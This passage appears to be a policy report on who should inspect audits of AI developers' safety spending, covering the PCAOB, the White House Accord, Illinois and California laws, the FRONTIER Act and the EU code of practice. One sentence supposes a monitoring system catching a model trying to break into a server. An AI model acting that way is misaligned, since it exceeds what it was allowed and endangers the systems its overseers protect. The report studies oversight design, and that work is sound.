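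In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. Supporters said a separate board duplicated the SEC's work at too high a cost. Opponents said the SEC lacked inspectors and might lose experienced staff in the move. The Senate parliamentarian ruled that the change didn't belong in a budget bill, and the Senate dropped it.

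Erica Williams, the PCAOB's chair, left in July 2025, apparently at the request of the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, according to Canadian Accountant. CFO Dive reported that the SEC approved a $362 million budget for the board for 2026, 9.4 percent less than the year before, and cut the levy on companies and brokers by 18.4 percent. The SEC also cut the chair's pay by 52 percent and other members' pay by 42 percent, which Atkins said would fit better with "the ethos of public service". Lower pay may make the jobs less attractive to people who could earn far more at an accounting firm.

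Logothetis and two other new members took office in February 2026. Their priorities have included:

- using firms' own internal assessments to identify risky audits, which Logothetis says could let the board inspect more of them, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026);
- dropping a 2024 requirement that the largest firms bring in an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, as Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reported in June;
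- closing the office that represents investors within the board, according to Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*.

In PCAOB's *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan*, a board member said that inspections would concentrate more on firms' quality control systems. A reasonable argument for this is that a firm with a weak system will keep producing weak audits, however many of them inspectors criticise. But inspectors who rely on a firm's own assessment of its risks may look where the firm expects them to, and a firm's records can be false, as when Borgers documented planning meetings that never happened. One member also argued, in PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, that such a shift would allow the board to employ fewer inspectors.

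Discipline has fallen faster than inspection. The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026) counted 39 cases against auditors by the PCAOB and the SEC together in 2025, a third fewer than in 2024. The PCAOB brought 84 percent of its cases for the year, and imposed 98 percent of its penalties, before Williams resigned in July. The board's legal authority seems secure for now, since a federal court ruled for it on 30 September 2026 in a challenge by two anonymous auditors (Plotnick, 2026, *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win*).

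In November the board approved a five-year plan and a $350 million budget for 2027. The SEC still has to confirm the budget. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the plan directs disciplinary work towards misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. The politics may change again. *US SEC enforcement activity plunges two years into Trump administration* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, who is likely to chair the Senate Banking Committee in 2027, promising that the new Democratic majority would scrutinise the SEC closely.

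The levy has protected the board from the accounting firms but not from the politicians who appoint its members and approve its spending. A law on safety spending could set the levy by formula, so that no one had to approve it each year, and stagger members' terms. But since the 2010 ruling, Congress has had limited power to protect such officials from dismissal.

### Could the PCAOB inspect a safety attestation?

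As the law stands, the PCAOB almost certainly could not oversee an attestation of D's safety spending ratio. The PCAOB (2025) describes its job as overseeing audits of public companies and of brokers registered with the SEC. Sarbanes-Oxley defines an audit as an examination of a company's financial statements, which don't include a safety spending ratio. Whether the board could act would therefore depend on who D is and where it publishes the figure.

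| How D reports its 20 percent | Could the PCAOB inspect the attestor's work? |
|---|---|
| D is a private company and publishes the figure on its website | No |
| D is listed and includes the figure in the unaudited part of its annual report | No, although its financial auditor must read that part for obvious inconsistencies |
| An accounting rule puts the figure in the notes to D's financial statements | Yes, as part of the ordinary audit |
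| A new law makes D file a separate attestation and extends the board's remit to it | Yes |

For the figure to appear in the notes, either the SEC or the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, would have to define safety spending. Neither has expertise in machine learning. The PCAOB would also inspect only accounting firms, because only they can register to audit public companies. It would have no power over METR or another technical auditor that signed the attestation.

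Congress has extended the PCAOB's remit before, to cover brokers' auditors. Brokers must file a report each year on how they comply with rules that protect customers' money, and their auditors have to examine or review it. PCAOB inspectors check this attestation work as well as the audits of brokers' accounts, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Publishes Annual Report on Broker-Dealer Audits* (2026). Inspectors still found faults with 66 percent of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, down from more than 75 percent in 2024, Bloomberg Tax reported in *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). The inspection programme was still officially temporary 16 years after Congress authorised it, though Logothetis wants a permanent one by early 2027.

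The SEC took a lighter approach in its abandoned climate rules. They would have required a company to disclose whether any oversight programme inspected the reviewer of its greenhouse-gas figures, and whether the programme covered that kind of work. An AI developer could make the same disclosure about its safety attestor without any new law. At present, it would usually name the AICPA's peer review if the attestor were an accounting firm, and report no oversight programme if it were a technical auditor.

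### Six developers instead of six thousand companies

The PCAOB checks audits in a large market. *Aandeel big four op Amerikaanse controlemarkt stabiel* (Accountancy Vanmorgen, 2026) reports that the Big Four audit about 3,100 companies that file with the SEC, or 51 percent of the total, which implies a total of roughly 6,000. It also reports that 219 American firms compete outside the ten largest. There are perhaps six leading AI developers, so oversight of their audits would work differently.

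With so few attestations, a deficiency rate would tell the public very little. Suppose auditors did inadequate work on 28 percent of safety attestations, EY's rate in 2024. The chance that all six attestations in a given year would be sound anyway is:

(1 − 0.28)^6 = 0.72^6 ≈ 0.14, or 14 percent

So a perfect year would be quite likely even if auditors were generally careless. Telling a good set of auditors from a mediocre one would take several years, and the auditors might have changed by then. An overseer would do better to inspect every attestation in depth and publish its findings on each.

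Six reviews a year like the PCAOB's would be easily affordable. In 2025 the PCAOB spent about 6 percent less than its $399.7 million budget, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Approves Budget Decrease for 2026* (2025), and reviewed around 880 audits of companies and brokers. That is about $430,000 per audit, including the cost of standards, discipline and administration. At that rate, six reviews would cost about $2.6 million a year. The real cost would be higher, because a small body would have few cases to spread its fixed costs across.

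Finding inspectors for safety attestations would be harder. The PCAOB has more than 500 experienced inspectors, according to a PCAOB statement on its 2026 budget, and can recruit from an accounting profession that trains thousands of new auditors every year. Overseers of safety attestations would have to come from the same small pool as the attestors, so some would be checking former colleagues or future employers.

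The board's inspectors also work from settled rules. Accounting standards specify when a company may record a sale, so an inspector can tell whether the auditor tested the right thing. If an auditor accepted D's preference training as safety work, an inspector could check that the auditor had read the projects, recorded any disagreement between specialists and applied the regulator's definition. These checks would catch careless work, but not a generous reading of a loose definition. An overseer could still help by collecting disputed cases and asking the regulator to rule on them, so that the definition became clearer each year.

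Public inspection reports might even backfire. Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* records that audit committee chairs told the PCAOB they use its inspection reports to judge their auditors. Directors have reason to want a careful auditor, because investors can sue over false accounts. A developer whose safety spending is close to a legal minimum may want a careless one, and a published list of deficiencies would show it whom to hire. Publication would be much safer if the regulator chose the auditor or barred auditors with repeated deficiencies.

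Speed also matters more in AI. The PCAOB's August 2026 reports on the Big Four covered inspections in 2025, mostly of 2024 accounts. On that timetable, the public would learn of poor work by D's auditor about 20 months after the end of the year in question, by which time D would probably have replaced every model it sold that year. The PCAOB published the previous set of reports in March, so a delay that long isn't inevitable. Inspectors of safety attestations could also start before the auditor finished, as long as the auditor didn't know which projects they would look at.

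## What AI audit rules now require of auditors

No AI law yet creates an inspector of auditors like the PCAOB. The existing rules on outside audits of AI developers, and the main federal proposal, cover whether safeguards work and whether a developer follows its own safety plan. They still matter here because a legislature that wanted someone to attest spending would probably add that job to one of these audits and apply the audit's rules on who may do the work.

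### The White House Accord

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company promises four layers of protection: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors that receives everyone's reports. The Accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding.

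According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), a single clause of the accord provides for "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether each company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. If D had signed, its auditor might confirm that its monitoring system caught a model trying to break into a server. But the auditor would have no reason to ask what the system cost, or whether D had counted it as safety research.

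According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies met with the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They only "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the January date. An auditor could therefore take the job a month before the standards exist, and the companies that pay for the audit will write those standards.

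The Accord does not address assessors' qualifications or independence. Desai, whose firm sells such assessments, wants to fix this with minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business ties before work starts, and independent review of their quality. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the Accord also does not name a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

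There is a good argument for delaying licences under the Accord, because the profession hardly exists and strict qualifications set now might admit only two or three organisations. The shortage of auditors is a poor reason to leave out conflicts of interest, though, because a rule against owning shares in the client would work just as well with five auditors as with fifty.

### Illinois and California

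Illinois is the first American state to require annual independent audits of whether AI developers comply with its frontier safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The audits, required by SB 315, begin in 2028. Early drafts of California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, also included annual audits, starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill.

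The Illinois law has no spending test. Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, which the law covers, took part in the negotiations. Their involvement may explain why the industry has accepted the audits, but it also suggests that an amendment on spending would meet more resistance, since it would let someone examine the companies' budgets.

California took a different approach in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about the auditors themselves. Under SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney first proposed in 2025, the state approves private verification organisations and developers choose whether to use one. An organisation seeking approval submits a plan for measuring and reducing risk, and the state judges the plan without writing its own technical tests. An early version would also have protected verified developers from some injury lawsuits, which would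 have given D a strong reason to seek a certificate and a lenient verifier.

AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors. As Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed it, a state agency would run the register and take reports of misconduct by anyone on it, and auditors would have to give clients a written report with specified contents. A register makes auditors easier to find and to complain about. But enrolment demands much less than a licence, because an AI auditor would mainly have to supply information and pay a fee, while an accountant has to pass examinations before signing an audit.

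### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed rules are still only a proposal. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and sets heavier duties for those that also pass certain levels of revenue and spending.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Outside checks |
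|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | None required |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Annual audit and a licensed verifier |

The annual audit tests whether a large developer has followed its published safety framework. The auditor must show competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. The developer must give the auditor access to all the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, but can require it to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and take no copies. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

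The very largest developers would also need an independent verification organisation to judge whether their safety framework is good enough and whether they follow it. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license these verifiers. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the whole AI industry, disclose where their money comes from and describe their methods and staff. A verifier could hand part of the work to specialists but would remain responsible for all of it, much as an accountant does under AT-C 205. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes first.

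The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if the verifier misled the government about its plan, lost its independence or failed to meet its obligations. A verifier could also lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this approach, argues that competing verifiers with revocable licences will keep up with the science better than tests written into law. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for the same flexibility.

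Judging verifiers by results makes sense for safeguards, because a model's failures sometimes become public, but it would do little for spending, where mistakes don't become public in this way.

The bill gives the market some time to grow. A very large developer would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed the first one with room for clients, and GAO would report every year on the number of verifiers, their capacity and their independence. The risk is that no such verifier is ever licensed, in which case the requirement would never take effect. A critique called *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues more broadly that the bill does little to set up the regulator. The fees that the bill authorises would cover only the register of developers, not the licensing of verifiers.

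A licensed verifier would be immune from lawsuits over losses that result when a catastrophic risk in a model it assessed comes to pass. The only exception is for death or serious injury that the verifier caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove with clear and convincing evidence. The immunity does not seem to cover shareholders' losses from a false spending figure, because those would not result from a catastrophe. The ordinary annual auditor would get no immunity.

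The bill also bars verifiers from knowingly making misrepresentations, but its verification provisions set fines only for developers, of up to $1 million a day for each violation. A dishonest verifier would risk losing its licence, and possibly being prosecuted under the general law against lying to the federal government.

The bill's future is uncertain. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described an absence of comprehensive federal legislation. If the bill hasn't passed when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control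 both chambers, by 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

In November, Rep. Lori Trahan outlined a stronger version of the bill, which would expand independent verification and let officials order developers to fix weak safeguards. It would also let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but Trahan had not released the full text. Her office explained in July, in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), that the earlier version would stop states from imposing new duties in areas that include third-party auditing, and named the Illinois law as a target. Under that version, a state that ordered an audit of safety spending would probably face a legal challenge.

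### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most powerful general-purpose models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that companies can sign to show how they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

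The code generally requires signatories to have independent outside evaluators test such a model, in addition to their own tests. Evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing, such as biological weapons, and experience of evaluating models. They must also keep the developer's information secure. The developer must give them suitable versions of the model and enough time. A developer is exempt if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluators. The second exemption allows for the small number of evaluators in the market, but a developer could easily qualify for it by offering them unattractive terms.

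The code also comes closer than the American rules to addressing safety spending. A signatory's governing bodies must ensure that the people responsible for managing systemic risk get suitable resources, including money and computing power. But it sets no amount, and outside evaluators test the models without checking the budget. The AI Act requires developers to document the computing power used to train a model, which would help an attestor confirm part of D's total.

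### The rules side by side

The entries for the two California laws follow the bills as their sponsors proposed them.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who may audit | Access and reports | Oversight and liability of the auditor | Is spending covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary, with auditors due by 31 December | An "independent" auditor or evaluator, undefined | Reports to a board committee | No regulator, ordinary liability | No |
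| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | An independent outsider | Annual audit of safeguards | No verifier licence or liability shield | No |
| California SB 813 | Signed in September 2026 | Verifiers the state approves | Tests follow the verifier's approved plan | State can withdraw approval | No |
| California AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | Auditors enrolled on a state register | Written report to the client | Anyone can report misconduct | No |
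| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Bill in committee | Competent outsider with no financial interest in the developer | Records and staff as needed, public summary | No licence, ordinary liability | Only to decide who must comply |
| FRONTIER Act, verifier | Bill in committee | Licensed body independent of the AI industry | Unredacted records, report every six months or sooner | Revocable licence, broad immunity | Only to decide who must comply |
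| EU code of practice | In use, with fines possible since August 2026 | Independent evaluators with proven skills | Model access and time to test | No licence for evaluators | Boards must provide resources, but evaluators don't check them |

The Illinois entry on licences and liability is based on IAPP's *A view from DC*, which describes both as the first federal draft's additions to the Illinois model.

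### A spending figure without a safety ratio

Someone would have to measure AI development spending under the FRONTIER Act, even though the bill sets no minimum for safety spending. The bill defines development spending as amounts paid or incurred for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the company treats them in its accounts or tax return. A developer therefore could not shrink the figure by recording chips as a long-term asset and spreading their cost over several years.

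This is a harder number to produce than revenue, which financial auditors already check every year. Consider Developer G, an invented company with $6 billion of revenue over the past 36 months. It spent $9.1 billion in that period on work that was plainly AI development. It also paid $1.5 billion for chips that it uses partly for development and partly to serve customers. The total depends on the share of the chips' time that counts as development:

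total = 9.1 + 1.5 × development share

If the share is 55 percent, the total is about $9.93 billion and G needs only an annual audit. If the share is 65 percent, the total is about $10.08 billion and G must also hire a licensed verifier. The dividing line is 60 percent, and the evidence would come from G's own job logs, as with D.

An auditor would compare the total with G's audited accounts, look for development costs in product budgets, and test the logs behind the 60 percent. The auditor would also add the spending of companies under common control with G and remove payments between them, which would otherwise count twice. Because the bill measures the 36 months again on the first day of every month, the auditor would need to put each payment in the right month. These are accounting tasks, and only deciding whether a borderline job was development might require an engineer.

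The threshold could also tolerate far more error than a safety ratio. If G's 36-month total grows by $300 million a month, a $150 million error moves the date G crosses the threshold by about two weeks. No plausible error would change the result for D, which would have spent about $30 billion over three years.

But the bill does not require anyone to check the figure. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the Under Secretary, which covers names, addresses, owners and contacts but not spending. G would decide its own tier, and only its accountants might know how close the decision was.

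G would gain from understating its AI development spending, because a lower total keeps it out of the stricter tier. D would gain too, because a lower total makes a minimum safety ratio easier to meet. One examination of that spending could therefore catch both, and would provide the denominator for a future safety ratio. The bill already counts evaluation and security as development, so the total would include much of D's safety work, as the ratio requires. It is less clear whether interpretability research that never changed a model counts, and a regulator would need to say that it does.

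### How well the rules fit the evidence

The EU code and the FRONTIER Act have the strongest provisions on auditor competence, but the expertise they describe is in AI models. Neither requires expertise in tracing the cost of a chip or spotting an inflated internal price. The FRONTIER Act would also let an audit firm qualify by contracting with technical experts, though HMRC's experience suggests that access to experts is not enough.

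The FRONTIER Act goes furthest on conflicts of interest, although its two kinds of audit follow different rules. For the annual audit, it bars fees that depend on the result and financial interests. It doesn't clearly bar business relationships, so a consultancy that earned hundreds of millions of dollars helping customers use D's models might still qualify if neither company owned shares in the other. The licensing rules for verifiers are broader because they cover independence from the whole industry. They might exclude large accounting firms that sell AI products, which would shrink an already small market. METR could have the opposite problem, because it refuses money from developers and the bill provides for developers to hire their verifiers.

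All of these rules let the developer choose its auditor. Licensing alone would not fix that, since Gujarat's auditors could also lose their certificates. The EU's AI Act provides one alternative by letting the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it.

Inspection of auditors hardly exists. The nearest equivalent is in the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings. The Under Secretary could also demand a verifier's full report and the material behind it, which is roughly what PCAOB inspectors read. But the bill does not require a yearly programme, a random sample or published results. The Under Secretary could use the power as rarely as once in five years, and annual auditors outside the licensing system would not face it at all. California's register would at least give people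 a place to complain about auditors, but complaints depend on outsiders noticing bad work.

An attestor would also want to hear from employees. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act included whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The sponsors later split that draft into 11 bills, and the FRONTIER Act's nine sections contain no such protections. An engineer at D who told the auditor about a relabelled job would have to rely on other laws for protection.

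### Four additions that would cover spending

The FRONTIER Act's annual audit would need the least change to cover D's ratio, because it already provides for access, a signed report and publication. Congress could require the report to include the auditor's opinion on the developer's stated safety spending, and add four rules to support that requirement.

First, Congress would need to define safety spending. The bill's measure of AI development spending could serve as the total. Congress could leave the details of the definition to the Under Secretary, who must already publish draft regulations for comment, and that process would also help the criteria pass the test in AT-C 105. The Under Secretary could require developers to report the ratio of safety spending to the total both with and without overlapping work. The auditor would then need technical help only to check which work overlapped.

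D would also need a cost-allocation rule, which could be short. Developers would charge each team the actual cost of the chips it used and count payments to organisations they control at cost. That would deal with D's inflated chip price, and with its grants in credits if the rule covered credits as well as cash.

The bill would require developers to keep each full audit report for as long as they deploy the model and for five years afterwards, but not the underlying evidence. It needs a small addition, which could require developers to keep a description of each large compute job, signed before the job began, and a record of any later change to the job's label. Without these records, D could alter its logs in December so that they look complete and consistent when the auditor sees them in January.

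The last addition is certification by the developer's officers. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the chief executive and finance chief of a public company certify its financial reports, and an executive who wilfully certifies a false one can face up to 20 years in prison. The FRONTIER Act would require the lead auditor to sign the audit but would not require anyone at the developer to certify a spending figure. D's finance chief could certify the total and its head of research the job labels, since neither knows enough to certify both. The penalty need not be as severe as the one for company accounts. If the bill's existing fines applied to a spending duty, D could be fined up to $365 million for a false figure left uncorrected for a year.

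Illinois may be able to act sooner than Congress. State law already requires audits starting in 2028, so legislators could add the same rules during 2027. The state would need to find people able to define safety spending, and a later federal law might override its rules unless Congress adopts the November outline.
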